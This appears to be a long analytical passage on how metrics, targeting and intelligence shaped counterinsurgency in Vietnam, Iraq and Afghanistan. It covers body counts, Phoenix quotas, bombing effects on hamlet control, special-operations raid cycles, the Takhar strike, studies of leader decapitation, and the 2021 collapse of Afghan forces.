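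During Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the Ninth Infantry Division reported killing nearly 10,900 enemy fighters in the densely populated Mekong Delta but captured fewer than 750 weapons. Commanders explained that many guerrillas had been unarmed or had lost their guns in the canals, but a later Army inquiry estimated that civilian casualties might have reached 5,000 to 7,000. In 1970 the Army's general counsel found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation that body counts encouraged troops to break the rules on when they could fire. Dell and Querubin also cite a survey of generals who had commanded in Vietnam, in which only 19 percent said that troops had followed those rules carefully before the My Lai massacre became public in late 1969.

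The Phoenix program was supposed to be more selective. From 1967 it pooled intelligence from the CIA and the South Vietnamese police and army to identify members of the Viet Cong's political organization, such as recruiters and tax collectors. Phoenix officials counted a member as "neutralized" if he was dead or in custody or had defected. For 1969 they set a national goal of about 1,800 neutralizations a month and divided it into quotas for provinces and districts. They reported 19,534 for the year, including 6,187 killed.

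Districts had easier ways to fill a quota than finding a well-hidden party secretary. They could arrest minor figures or people whom a neighbor had denounced over a private quarrel, or list some of the dead from an ordinary firefight as party officials. Many prisoners were soon released, often after paying a bribe, but still counted toward the quota. From 1970 prisoners counted only after they were sentenced, which removed the reward for catching and releasing people, though sentencing committees did not have to hold a trial.

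After the war, several Communist leaders said that Phoenix had hurt them badly, so the program did hit real targets. But although it was meant to be selective, its quotas gave officials a reason to go after villagers who stayed out of politics too. The quotas therefore raised *q*, the chance of harm after complying.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general rule that a measure stops being reliable once people have to meet targets for it. Body counts and Phoenix quotas fit this rule well, because units and districts could raise the numbers without weakening the enemy. Hamlet grades came under similar pressure after Tet, when the Accelerated Pacification Campaign set out to drive the Viet Cong from hamlets graded D or E. Moving troops into those hamlets could bring real improvement, but advisers who had to report on the campaign also had a new reason to judge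 that a hamlet had improved.

### Why a quiet hamlet could be a lost one

Measures of violence can also mislead, even when reported honestly, because a hamlet with no attacks may be firmly under government control or so completely under insurgent control that the insurgents have nobody left to attack. Kalyvas and Kocher's *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, which uses the hamlet records, found that killings of civilians depended on how much of the territory each side controlled. If the Viet Cong start to lose control of a hamlet and begin to fight for it, attacks will rise as the government's position improves.

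Kocher and colleagues therefore studied control instead of attacks. They used a five-point index from the revised system that rated the presence and activity of Viet Cong military units near each hamlet. They combined it with pilots' reports of where they had dropped bombs, and followed about 10,000 hamlets from July to December 1969. A hamlet counted as bombed if a strike landed within two kilometers of its center. These strikes were part of the struggle for the villages, whereas the bombing of North Vietnam was meant to influence Hanoi.

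Among the hamlets under full Viet Cong control in July, 74 percent of those bombed in September were still under full control in December, compared with 51 percent of those not bombed that month. The difference could exist because American planes bombed the places where the Viet Cong were strongest. Pilots struck near hamlets under full Viet Cong control about ten times as often as near those under full government control.

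Kocher and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. First, they compared bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had similar terrain, population, wealth and earlier control. Bombing made a hamlet under full Viet Cong control about 13 percentage points more likely to remain so. It made a hamlet under moderate government control about 10 points less likely to remain so, mostly because it became more likely to shift toward the Viet Cong. This method could not adjust for factors they had no data on, including ground troops.

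In the other, they predicted September's bombing from each hamlet's control ratings in July and August, then related the predicted bombing to control in December while holding September's rating constant. This works only if the July and August ratings have no other connection with December's. Dell and Querubin think this is unlikely, and one reason to agree is that a single month's rating is noisy, so earlier ratings carry extra information about who really controlled the hamlet. The estimated effects also seem too large. In one version, bombing moved a hamlet 9.2 points toward the Viet Cong on a scale that runs only from 1 to 5. The comparison of similar hamlets gives more believable estimates.

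### Bombing at the rounding thresholds

Dell and Querubin used the way the computer rounded its scores to make a cleaner comparison. Air planners consulted the hamlet grades, among other things, when choosing where to bomb, and they were more likely to bomb hamlets with low grades. They saw only the whole number. The computer rounded a topic score of 4.49 down to 4 and one of 4.51 up to 5, so two nearly identical hamlets could receive different overall grades. Dell and Querubin found the secret probability tables in uncataloged papers at an Army base in Washington, recalculated the unrounded scores and compared hamlets just above and below each threshold.

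Scoring just below a threshold raised the share of months with air or artillery strikes near people's homes by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter. The average share was 28 percent. Hamlets just above and just below the thresholds had been similar beforehand. During the 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated scores but planners did not receive them, falling below a threshold did not affect later bombing. The grades also did not directly affect where ground troops went, so the comparison isolates the effect of the strikes fairly well.

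| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of average bombing compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organization active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
| Village government collects taxes regularly | 70% | −25 points |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 points |
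| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |

The guerrilla squads were made up of local people, so their growth means that more villagers were fighting, not just that outside units had moved in. Dell and Querubin found little sign that bombing one place made people nearby more cautious. They also found no mass movement to the cities, which some American strategists had hoped for because the government had more control there. Economic damage appeared later than the loss of security and was weaker, which suggests that anger mattered more than poverty.

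The bombing also gave villagers poor incentives. Leaflets warned them that sheltering the Viet Cong would bring "death from the sky," but villagers without weapons could hardly evict armed guerrillas. A common type of bomber put only half its bombs within 447 feet of the target, so a family that had refused to help the guerrillas was in about as much danger as one that had fed them (*p* and *q* were nearly equal).

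These estimates are imprecise. The 27-point effect on guerrilla squads has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 49 points, so its direction is much better established than its size. The method also measures only the effect of bombing places on thin evidence, because planners with good intelligence about a target would have bombed it whatever its grade. About four-fifths of the hamlets were near the line between A and B or between B and C, so the study provides little evidence about strikes on Viet Cong strongholds.

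Planners responded to low grades by bombing. The bombing strengthened the Viet Cong, which lowered the next quarter's grades and led to more bombing. This cycle did not depend on advisers falsifying grades, and an accurate system would have had the same problem as long as planners responded this way.

Lyall's finding that shelling reduced insurgent attacks in Chechnya appears to contradict both studies. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the Viet Cong, with their party hierarchy and outside support, were harder for a village to push out than Chechnya's local bands. They also point out that Lyall measured attacks rather than control. This difference in measurement cannot be the whole explanation, because Dell and Querubin also counted attacks and found that they rose.

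Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between a US Marine region and an Army region. The Marines put small units in the villages and built schools and roads, while the Army relied more on firepower. Hamlets just inside the Marine region suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and their residents thought better of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. The two services may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one based on rounding.

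### Pacification gains and the defeat of 1975

Revisionist historians such as Lewis Sorley reply that pacification was working by the early 1970s, and that South Vietnam fell to a conventional invasion, not guerrillas. The records support much of this. By 1971 most hamlets had come under government control, and in documents captured in 1969, Communists complained about the program's success. In 1972 North Vietnam attacked with tanks and heavy artillery, and South Vietnamese troops stopped the offensive with the help of massive American air power. The last American combat forces left in early 1973. The North Vietnamese army attacked again in March 1975 and took Saigon on April 30.

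The collapse does not prove that the hamlet grades were worthless or that nobody could have pacified the countryside, because an armored division can overrun a village that has no guerrillas. Kocher and colleagues think the gains came from a shift away from seeking big battles and toward occupying hamlets. That is plausible, but the Viet Cong had also lost many of their best people at Tet, and a study of bombing cannot separate the two causes.

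Kocher and colleagues chose late 1969 partly because pacification was going well then, yet the bombed hamlets still did worse than similar ones nearby, so the gains in pacification do not justify the bombing. The gains also do not show that the United States was close to its goal of a South Vietnamese state that could survive without large-scale American help. The grades measured conditions in hamlets while American money and aircraft supported the government, not whether the army would hold together afterward. In 1975, many soldiers left their units during the retreat from the Central Highlands to get their families to safety.

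Many revisionists blame the fall of South Vietnam on Congress, which cut military aid to Saigon in 1974. More aid might have saved the country for a time. But if it still depended on that aid, even the most successful phase of pacification had not lowered the yearly cost of control to an amount that American voters would keep paying.

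## Raid and strike networks in Iraq and Afghanistan

After 2004, American special operations forces in Iraq tried to find the members of a hidden organization and remove them one by one, as the Phoenix program had been meant to do in Vietnam. The forces had drones, could track mobile phones, and learned to use what they seized in one raid to plan the next. Their main target was al-Qaeda in Iraq, a Sunni extremist group led by the Jordanian Abu Musab al-Zarqawi. The group's suicide bombers killed thousands of Iraqis. The same method later became central to the war in Afghanistan.

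### The raid cycle

In October 2003, Major General Stanley McChrystal took command of the task force hunting Zarqawi. Its teams were good at capturing people but learned little from them, according to Modern War Institute's *Rapid and Radical Adaptation in Counterinsurgency*. Captured computers and phones piled up in storage rooms, and the teams often sat idle for days waiting for a new target. In April 2004 they carried out only ten operations against Zarqawi's network.

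That summer the task force adopted a five-step cycle: find, fix, finish, exploit and analyze. In *F3EAD*, American officers Faint and Harris (2012) add a sixth step, disseminate, because units tend to keep what they learn to themselves.

| Step | What the force did | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Chose a starting point, such as a name, a phone or a house | Informers, intercepted calls, earlier prisoners |
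| Fix | Worked out exactly where the target was | Aircraft watching day and night |
| Finish | Captured or killed the target | Assault troops ready to leave within minutes |
| Exploit | Questioned prisoners and searched papers, phones and computers | Interrogators, linguists, technicians |
| Analyze | Worked out how people and places were connected | Analysts working beside the raiders |
| Disseminate | Shared the results with other units and agencies | Common databases, daily video conferences |

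Aircraft cameras saw only a small area at a time, so crews could not search a whole city for insurgents. *Employing ISR* (Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell, 2008) explains that they needed other intelligence to know where to look. An intercepted call could locate a phone without revealing who was holding it. Video could follow a man without identifying him, although analysts who had watched someone long enough could sometimes recognize his walk. An informer might know a man's plans but not his address. The task force therefore combined these sources and usually kept three aircraft on one target instead of sharing them among many units.

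The last three steps produced the next targets, so the raiders preferred to capture people rather than kill them. They sketched where they had found each person and object so that interrogators could tell which phone belonged to whom. The task force sent the contents of captured devices to Washington by satellite, and specialists there could discuss them with the task force within hours. The interrogation staff grew from about a dozen to more than 100. In 2006, The New York Times reported that members of the task force had beaten prisoners at a camp near Baghdad's airport.

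Zarqawi's death shows how the steps fitted together. Prisoners helped interrogators identify his spiritual adviser, and aircraft followed the adviser to a house north of Baghdad. American jets bombed the house on June 7, 2006. Flynn and colleagues report that more than 600 hours of surveillance led to the strike. That night, troops raided 17 other sites they had been watching.

This kind of cycle grows when the average raid yields leads for more than one further raid. McChrystal Group's *2014 PPI Annual Symposium* (2014) reports 18 raids in Iraq in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006, an average increase of about 12 percent a month. But as with body counts in Vietnam, the number of raids can rise without the enemy getting weaker. In a critical comment on Faint and Harris's article, Keith Dear wrote that because the method feeds itself, it keeps running even when it delivers less than its supporters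 promise.

### The surge and the Sunni Awakening

Frequent raids did not calm Iraq by themselves. The task force was conducting 300 raids a month by August 2006, when violence was killing more than 1,500 civilians a month. The following May, monthly civilian deaths were still above 1,700. By December 2007 they had fallen to about 500, and American military deaths had dropped from 126 in May to 23.

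Two other things had changed. In the autumn of 2006, Sunni tribes around the city of Ramadi turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq and began working with American troops in return for protection. This movement, the Anbar Awakening, spread during 2007 through local armed groups called the Sons of Iraq. The United States paid their members, who numbered about 100,000 by the end of the year and included many former insurgents. The second change was the "surge" of roughly 30,000 more American troops, which President Bush announced in January 2007. The new American commander in Iraq, General David Petraeus, moved soldiers out of large bases and into neighborhoods.

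In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro examined whether the surge of US troops or the Sons of Iraq could have worked without the other. They used 193,264 military incident reports and interviews with 70 officers, who told them when the Sons of Iraq started work in each of 38 areas. Violence fell each month by an average of 2.5 percent of its peak level before the Sons of Iraq started and 5.8 percent afterward. The decline sped up in 24 of the 38 areas. At the earlier pace, violence in July 2008, when the last surge brigade left, would have been no lower than in mid-2006.

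They concluded that the surge was necessary too. Sunni groups had tried to break with al-Qaeda in Iraq before, but the Americans had too few troops nearby to protect them, and al-Qaeda's assassins targeted them and their families. In 2007 American soldiers could defend people who changed sides. Raids raised the danger of staying with the insurgency (*p*), and protection lowered the danger of leaving it (*q*).

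The statistical support is good but not overwhelming. If each area had been equally likely to go either way, 24 or more would have shown faster declines by chance about 7 percent of the time. The pattern held when Biddle and colleagues changed the length of the periods they compared. Some of the exceptions had unusually many soldiers. In Diyala province, about 25,000 American and 50,000 Iraqi troops reduced violence without the Sons of Iraq, but the coalition could not have kept up that concentration of troops across the country. But Minkov and Tikuisis find in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq* that violence had generally peaked before the surge, so something else must have started the decline.

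Raids are one possible explanation for the decline in violence in Iraq. In *Secret Weapon* (2011), Lamb and Munsing argue that teams drawn from several agencies put the insurgents on the defensive, which gave efforts to protect the population time to work. Biddle and colleagues mention this explanation but do not test it. It would be hard to separate from their own explanation, because the former insurgents among the Sons of Iraq knew where their old comrades lived and stored bombs, and this knowledge made American operations far more effective. In an interview published in Bailey's *General David Petraeus* (2011), Petraeus called the raids successful throughout Iraq but said the biggest single development was probably reconciliation with former insurgents.

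### Al-Qaeda in Iraq after 2010

By 2010 the raids had badly damaged al-Qaeda in Iraq. That April, American and Iraqi forces killed its two top leaders. In June the American commander in Iraq, General Ray Odierno, said they had killed or captured 34 of its 42 senior figures in about three months. The Modern War Institute describes what remained as an underground group with a handful of cells.

The group recovered under a new leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. American troops left in December 2011. Iraq's Shia-led government gave permanent jobs to only some of the Sons of Iraq and arrested prominent Sunnis, while the civil war in Syria gave the group access to territory and recruits. The group also attacked Iraqi prisons and freed hundreds of experienced fighters. In June 2014, by then calling itself the Islamic State of Iraq and Syria, it captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, from a much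 larger Iraqi garrison that fled.

Modern War Institute argues that this does not undercut what the task force achieved. That is fair for 2008 to 2011, when far fewer people were dying. But if raids must continue to keep an enemy weak, control requires them every year, and the United States had stopped conducting them. The Iraqi government could have kept the Sunni tribes on its side, which might have mattered more than further raids, but American special forces could not make it do so. Flynn and colleagues had themselves written in 2008 that such operations cannot win a counterinsurgency and can only provide time for a political solution.

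### The Afghan campaign of 2010–11

McChrystal expanded the raids in Afghanistan after taking command there in 2009, and Petraeus expanded them again after replacing him in mid-2010. The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in the country, told The Long War Journal (2010) that special operations forces had carried out about 7,100 counterterrorism missions between May 30 and December 2. ISAF said these forces had killed or captured more than 600 insurgent leaders, killed over 2,000 other fighters and captured over 4,100.

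That was about 38 missions a day, nearly four times the rate in Iraq in August 2006, although the Iraqi figure may cover only one task force. It also amounted to about one leader for every 12 missions, but it is unclear who counted as a leader. *A Knock on the Door*, Strick van Linschoten and Kuehn's analysis of 3,771 ISAF press releases from late 2009 to September 2011, found that ISAF used "leader" and "facilitator" inconsistently, according to Khan's *Mapping Kill/Capture Missions in Afghanistan* (2011). ISAF (2011) objected that press releases are a misleading guide to what its operations achieved.

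Some local results were impressive. Petraeus said in an interview that in Badghis, a northwestern province, a handful of operations killed the Taliban's shadow governor (the head of its underground administration), his replacement and two subordinates. Many other leaders then left, and villagers who had been living in tents in the hills went home. In Andar, a district south of Kabul, only three of more than 100,000 people voted in September 2010. *Kill/Capture* (Grey and Edge, 2011) found the district center much safer six months later, after more than 40 raids across the province. But the government ran one school in the district, while the Taliban ran more than 20. An American sergeant there expected the Taliban to return if his unit left.

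Elsewhere the Taliban replaced commanders quickly. In Baghlan, in the north, Grey and Edge met a former foot soldier who led about 50 men because special forces had killed two commanders above him. The Taliban's head of operations there, Mullah Yunus, had also got his post after a raid killed his predecessor. He said he would not negotiate until the Americans left. John Nagl, a Pentagon adviser, conceded that many of the new commanders were more extreme, but thought their inexperience made them sloppier. A July 2009 CIA review, later published by WikiLeaks, had already judged the Taliban highly able to replace lost leaders.

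Raids disrupt a network less if it can replace its losses quickly. Matthew Hoh, a former American diplomat, estimated that the Taliban could replace a bomb maker in 30 to 40 days. By a rough calculation, if every post stays empty for 35 days after a raid and its next holder survives for a year, about 9 percent of posts are empty at any time. If raids cut survival to three months, the share rises to 28 percent. That is a serious disruption, but less experienced people still fill nearly three-quarters of the posts.

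The raids also angered Afghans who had no part in the fighting. Soldiers entered homes at night, and families considered it a disgrace for strange men to be among their women. In one raid that Grey and Edge filmed, troops went to the wrong compound, detained a tribal elder who said he supported the government, and released him hours later without charge. The military said that fewer than 1 percent of operations harmed civilians. At the rate of operations in late 2010, that could still have meant about 70 harmful operations in six months, and the figure excludes people detained by mistake, like the elder.

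The raids did not produce an Afghan Awakening either. By early 2011 Petraeus counted fewer than 1,000 defectors in recent months. Forty fighters in Kunduz had changed sides after a year on the run, but a month later the government had not paid them. Their commander was overheard telling a villager that they would be Taliban again if the Taliban won. Biddle and colleagues warned that Afghanistan had no equivalent of the Sons of Iraq, because its new village militias were mostly untrained civilians, while many of the Iraqis had been experienced insurgents. Raiding was also easier in Iraq, which the Fletcher Forum's *Transformative Force* calls an almost ideal place for such operations. The Taliban had sanctuaries in Pakistan that American ground troops could rarely enter.

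Since 2010 was the most violent year of the war up to then, critics could say the campaign was failing. Commanders answered that violence always rises at first when troops enter an enemy's safe havens. The hamlet records from Vietnam give this claim some support, but only a later fall in violence could have confirmed it in Afghanistan. The Taliban still controlled much of the countryside when the surge troops left in 2012, and they captured Kabul in 2021.

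### The Takhar strike

On September 2, 2010, American aircraft attacked a convoy in Takhar, a province in northern Afghanistan. ISAF announced that the strike had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's deputy shadow governor there and a senior member of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, an allied militant group. Local people said the aircraft had hit election campaigners and killed ten civilians. The most prominent was Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001 and was campaigning for a nephew who was running for parliament. Both sides agreed that the Americans had tracked Amanullah, but they disagreed about whether he was also Amin.

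For *The Takhar attack*, Clark (2011) interviewed survivors, Afghan officials and officers of the unit responsible. emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011) quotes her account of how the identification began. A prisoner's information led the Americans to his relative Amin, and they mapped the phones in contact with Amin's. Analysts then came to believe that Amin had taken over a SIM card in Kabul that he had previously called. The card belonged to Amanullah, but when its user called himself by that name, they took it for an alias. According to Registan, a senior officer told Clark that his unit had been targeting telephones rather than names.

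If an identification depends on four inferences, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being right, all four will be right only about 66 percent of the time. Watching the target for longer may not help. Petraeus cited days of constant surveillance as proof of who the man was, but video of someone carrying a phone cannot show whether analysts attached the right name to the phone. A few calls to people in Kabul might have shown this, because Amanullah lived there openly and often appeared in the media.

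ISAF stood by the strike. ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010) says its team was very confident that Amin had been in the vehicle, though it could not rule out civilian casualties. American officials also told Grey and Edge that insurgents had said afterward that the target was dead. The evidence that the strike hit the wrong man is stronger. Clark assembled separate biographies of the two men, and Michael Semple, a former UN official and an expert on the Taliban, found Amin alive in Pakistan and interviewed him. The Americans never published the intelligence that supposedly outweighed this evidence.

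ISAF's next announcements raise further doubts about how well it understood the Taliban in Takhar. On September 4 ISAF Joint Command reported capturing the man who had just replaced Amin as deputy governor. A day later DVIDS (2010), the military's news service, identified the deputy governor as a different man, whom troops had killed in the same operation. If ISAF was right that the post was vacant, the Taliban had filled it within a day, but by Clark's account it had not been vacant.

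The strike weakened the case for giving up for other former insurgents. Amanullah had stopped fighting nine years earlier but was killed because he was mistaken for a Taliban commander. This was a failure of assurance (a high *q*). Similar errors continued after the surge. Human Rights Watch's *The US Must Address the National Guard Shooting Suspect's CIA Training* (2026) reports that Afghan strike units under CIA direction, which expanded from 2017, often targeted civilians because of mistaken identity or poor intelligence. Some of these errors begin with a deliberately false tip.

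### Does removing leaders work?

Several researchers have used historical cases to study what happens when armed groups lose their leaders. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* and Bryan Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists*, both published in 2012, found that killing or capturing leaders helps governments. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) found that most groups survive the loss, especially if they are old, large or religious.

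| | Johnston | Price | Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 118 attempts to remove insurgent leaders, 1975–2003 | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | 298 removals of leaders, 1945–2004 |
| Compares | Successful attempts with failed ones | Groups that lost a leader with groups that did not | Groups that lost leaders with groups that did not |
| Counts as success | The war ends, the government wins or attacks fall | The group ends, even years later | The group is inactive for the next two years |

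Some of the disagreement comes from these definitions. Suppose that 5 percent of groups normally collapse each year, and that losing a leader raises this to 15 percent. By Price's approach, decapitation would triple the risk of collapse. By Jordan's two-year standard, it would fail 72 percent of the time. Jordan also counted each removal separately, so a group that lost four leaders over ten years and then collapsed would count as three failures and one success. Price followed each group through its whole life, and would record that this one ended.

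Definitions do not explain everything, because Jordan also found that losing leaders made many kinds of groups no more likely to collapse. The results also depend on which groups are compared. Governments seldom hunt the leaders of a tiny group that is about to fall apart, so the groups that never lose a leader include many short-lived ones, which makes decapitation look less effective. Price excluded groups that had made very few attacks and adjusted for differences such as size and age. The opposite bias is also possible, because leaders are easier to catch once their group is already losing.

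Johnston's design deals with this best. He compared successful attempts with failed ones because luck often decides whether a leader survives, such as when a bomb misses or a target leaves the house early. After successful attempts, wars ended sooner and governments won more often. But the two groups also differ in ways other than luck, because a government with good informers is more likely both to find the leader and to win the war for other reasons.

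Price found that losing a leader in its first year made a group more than eight times as likely to end, but this effect halved by the group's tenth year and disappeared after about 20 years. Jordan's later work attributes survival to bureaucracy, which gives a group rules for succession, and popular support, which supplies recruits. These findings fit the Taliban, who had been organized since 1994, collected taxes and ran courts. They fit al-Qaeda in Iraq less well, because it was younger and had lost much of its popular support by 2008, yet it outlived Zarqawi and both of the leaders who died in 2010.

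The three studies mostly concern the top leaders of armed groups, rather than heads of state like those the United States and its allies removed in Venezuela and Iran in 2026. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States targeted thousands of mid-level commanders and bomb makers, so none of the studies measured exactly what it was doing there. Constant raids at that level might wear out a group that could survive the loss of one well-known leader, but they also create many more chances to raid the wrong house.

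## The collapse of the Afghan Republic in 2021

In August 2021 the Taliban captured 33 of Afghanistan's 34 provinces in ten days, including the capital, Kabul. The government they overthrew, the Islamic Republic of Afghanistan, had relied for almost twenty years on American money, drones, raids and air strikes. Congress appropriated $148.2 billion to rebuild the country, as Arroyo reports in *Special Inspector General Publishes Afghanistan Audit* (2025). About $88 billion of that went to the army and police that collapsed, according to The Washington Times (2025).

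The most detailed public account of the collapse is *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an office Congress created in 2008 to audit reconstruction spending. The Defense and State departments denied SIGAR access to their staff and left most of its questions unanswered, so it relied heavily on former Afghan officials and officers. Many of them had reason to blame President Ashraf Ghani, the Americans or each other.

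### From the Doha agreement to the fall of Kabul

On February 29, 2020, American and Taliban negotiators signed an agreement in Doha, Qatar. The United States promised to withdraw all its troops and military contractors by May 1, 2021. The Taliban promised not to attack American forces, not to let others use Afghanistan to attack the United States or its allies, and to begin peace talks with the Afghan government. The Afghan government had no part in the negotiations but had to release 5,000 Taliban prisoners, which it agreed to do only after the United States threatened to withhold aid. One of the freed prisoners led the assault on Lashkar Gah, the capital of Helmand province, in July 2021.

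American air strikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came before the agreement. General Sami Sadat, who commanded the army corps in Helmand, told SIGAR that after the agreement, American aircraft attacked only fighters who were shooting at an Afghan post from within 150 meters. The Taliban could stop shooting, wait for the aircraft to leave and refuel, and start again. SIGAR could not confirm these rules because the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The Taliban carried out 45 percent more attacks in 2020 than in 2019.

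Ghani did not believe the Americans would leave. They had returned to help save the cities of Kunduz in 2015 and Ghazni in 2018, and he thought they could not leave until the peace talks succeeded. On April 14, 2021, President Biden announced that all troops and contractors would be out by September 11, whatever happened in the talks.

Afghan outposts began surrendering in large numbers in May. By June 19 the Taliban controlled 134 of the country's 407 districts and were contesting another 178. The Americans left Bagram, their main air base, at the start of July. Afghan officers said the Americans had gone at night and shut off the electricity without telling the base's new commander. The first provincial capital fell on August 6. President Ghani fled the country on August 15, and the Taliban entered his palace the same day. Panjshir, the last province to resist, fell in early September.

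### Paper soldiers and grounded helicopters

American officials said until the end that Afghanistan had about 300,000 soldiers and police. Some were "ghosts," people who had deserted, died or never existed but were kept on the payroll so that others could pocket their wages. Former officials gave much lower figures.

| Force | Official number | Number given by former officials |
|---|---|---|
| Army and police together | About 300,000 | 40,000 to 50,000 (finance minister); 50,000 to 100,000 at most (a provincial governor) |
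| Afghan Local Police | 17,000 on the payroll | 6,000 that the interior ministry could find |
| Police defending Kandahar City | 14,000 | 700 (reported secondhand) |

The lowest estimate comes from Khalid Payenda, the last finance minister, who left the country shortly before the collapse. Sadat and other officers said that the army, at least, had largely solved the problem by 2021. SIGAR concluded that the true number is unknown. A United Nations team estimated that the Taliban had between 58,000 and 100,000 fighters that year, so if Payenda was right, the government had fewer men than the Taliban.

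The official records were plainly wrong by the end. On June 24 they showed 111,850 national police, with 96.5 percent present for duty. On August 14 they showed 112,924, with 93.5 percent present. That is a drop of only about 2,400 police on duty, although most of the country had fallen to the Taliban by then.

The soldiers who did exist could not supply themselves. They were scattered across thousands of checkpoints, and as the Taliban cut the roads, more and more of the checkpoints could get food and ammunition only by air. Afghans could do most of the maintenance on the air force's Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopters, which the United States had been replacing with Black Hawks. American advisers had expected Afghans to maintain the Mi-17s entirely on their own by 2019, but after the switch they did not expect the air force to be self-sufficient until at least 2030.

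Three-quarters of the foreign contractors who maintained the aircraft left between April and June 2021. They could repair a damaged Black Hawk within 24 hours, but without them the Afghans had to send damaged helicopters to Dubai for weeks or months. Sadat said 60 percent of the Black Hawks were soon out of service. Contractors had also run the computerized inventory, so after they left, Afghan officials could hardly find out what was in their depots. Ghani had heard that his forces carried out 95 percent of their operations independently. According to an official close to him, he learned only in the last months that the figure excluded most of the supply and intelligence work.

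### Why soldiers surrendered together

The Taliban took most provinces through negotiated surrenders. They typically cut the road to an outpost, waited for its supplies to run low and then phoned the commander or sent village elders to him. Soldiers who handed over their weapons could leave safely, sometimes with 5,000 afghanis (about $60) for the journey. In Laghman province, elders spent ten days persuading the men at seven outposts to leave, and at least 120 soldiers and police gave up their weapons.

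The Taliban's surrender offers combined a believable threat with a believable promise of safety. In June the Taliban surrounded and killed about two dozen commandos in the north, which showed what could happen to troops who fought on without help. Soldiers who had surrendered and gone home were evidence that giving up was safe. The Taliban later went after some of the men they had promised to spare, but soldiers only needed to believe the promise when they were deciding whether to surrender.

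A commander's choice between fighting and surrendering also depended on whether he expected help. Suppose a commander who fights has a 5 percent chance of dying if help arrives and a 60 percent chance if it doesn't, while one who surrenders has a 10 percent chance. If he cares enough about his district to accept 15 percentage points of extra risk, he will fight only if he thinks help is at least 64 percent likely. Every surrender nearby makes help less likely, because it frees Taliban fighters to move on and gives them more weapons.

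The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how a cascade can occur when each person's decision depends on how many others have already acted. In a group of 100 commanders, the first might surrender whatever the others do, the second once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on. All 100 will then surrender. But if the second commander waits for two surrenders instead of one, only the first will surrender. Two armies with almost the same morale can therefore end very differently, which makes a collapse hard to predict. For the same reason, the speed of the collapse is weak evidence of how brave the average soldier was.

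A former senior official described the same process to SIGAR. Police who had not been paid for months took the Taliban's money and left their posts. Nearby soldiers assumed the police had made a deal and that they themselves would be butchered, so they ran too. In Spin Boldak, on the Pakistani border, the Taliban used loudspeakers to tell policemen still fighting that their commanders had already surrendered. Taliban negotiators also claimed that Washington had secretly agreed to hand over particular districts. Parts of the Doha agreement were secret, so soldiers could not easily check the claim.

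Many Afghans did fight. More than 60,000 soldiers and police had died in the war, and the army corps in Helmand fought on for two days after Ghani fled. Afghanistan had also seen cascades of defections before. David Barno, a retired American general who had commanded there, recalled that "everyone flipped their cards overnight" after the American invasion of 2001, when the Taliban were losing.

### Fingerprints and payrolls

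The Republic had unusually good tools for identifying people. American troops collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from local employees, military trainees and, where possible, everyone living in an area of operations. They often recorded a person's address, job and tribe as well. Fingerprints could identify an insurgent even if he changed his name. The Afghan government had its own biometric database and an electronic identity card.

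In 2016 the Pentagon began developing the Afghan Personnel and Pay System to remove ghost soldiers from the payroll. It was supposed to pay only people who held an authorized post and had fingerprints on file. By June 2021 it had cost $64.8 million, and the American command that oversaw the Afghan forces reported that more than 97 percent of army and police personnel had enrolled their biometrics.

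The payroll had no electronic link to the biometric database, so staff were supposed to compare the two by hand each month. SIGAR audited 175,195 army records and found 7,100 duplicate identity numbers and 1,009 invalid ones. The police data were probably worse, because many police files lacked information the system required.

These errors affect less than 5 percent of the army records, far too few to account for the ghosts that Payenda described. But an audit of identity numbers mainly catches people who never existed. A real soldier who enrolled and then deserted still had valid fingerprints on file. The system relied on his unit to report whether he was at his post, and officers there could profit from his absence. American and Afghan inspectors had made spot checks in person but stopped during the pandemic. The high enrollment figures and the reports of missing soldiers could therefore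 both be true.

Better data would have saved money and might have warned Kabul sooner, but it would not have made soldiers loyal. A payroll system can get wages to the right person, and an air force pilot told SIGAR that he was always paid on time because nobody could cheat the system. But a soldier who thinks the government will fall within weeks values safe passage today more than next month's salary. The Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group in Kabul, wrote that many Afghan fighters fight only while they are paid and believe they can win.

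The biometric records also became a danger to the people in them. By February 2023, SIGAR had received reports that the Taliban were trying to summon former government employees to get into servers that held biometric data. It could not establish whether anyone had wiped those servers. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the data held by the United States were not at risk, but this statement did not cover the Afghan government's databases. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022) notes that the Taliban kept most lower-ranking civil servants in their jobs, so some of the people who knew the old systems may still have been working there. The evidence shows that the Taliban tried to gain access, but not that they used the databases to hunt down former soldiers. The Taliban could also have found many of these soldiers by asking neighbors.

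### Which causes mattered most

SIGAR's interim report, *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022), called the American decision to withdraw the single most important factor in the collapse. John Sopko, who headed SIGAR, added that "there's a lot of blame to go around," as quoted in Northern California Public Media's *Why Afghanistan's forces fell immediately after the U.S. left*. The final version lists the withdrawal first among six short-term causes, followed by the loss of American support, the forces' inability to sustain themselves, Ghani's political appointments, the lack of a national security plan and the Taliban's skill in exploiting these weaknesses. It also lists eight older causes, including corruption and unrealistic American timetables.

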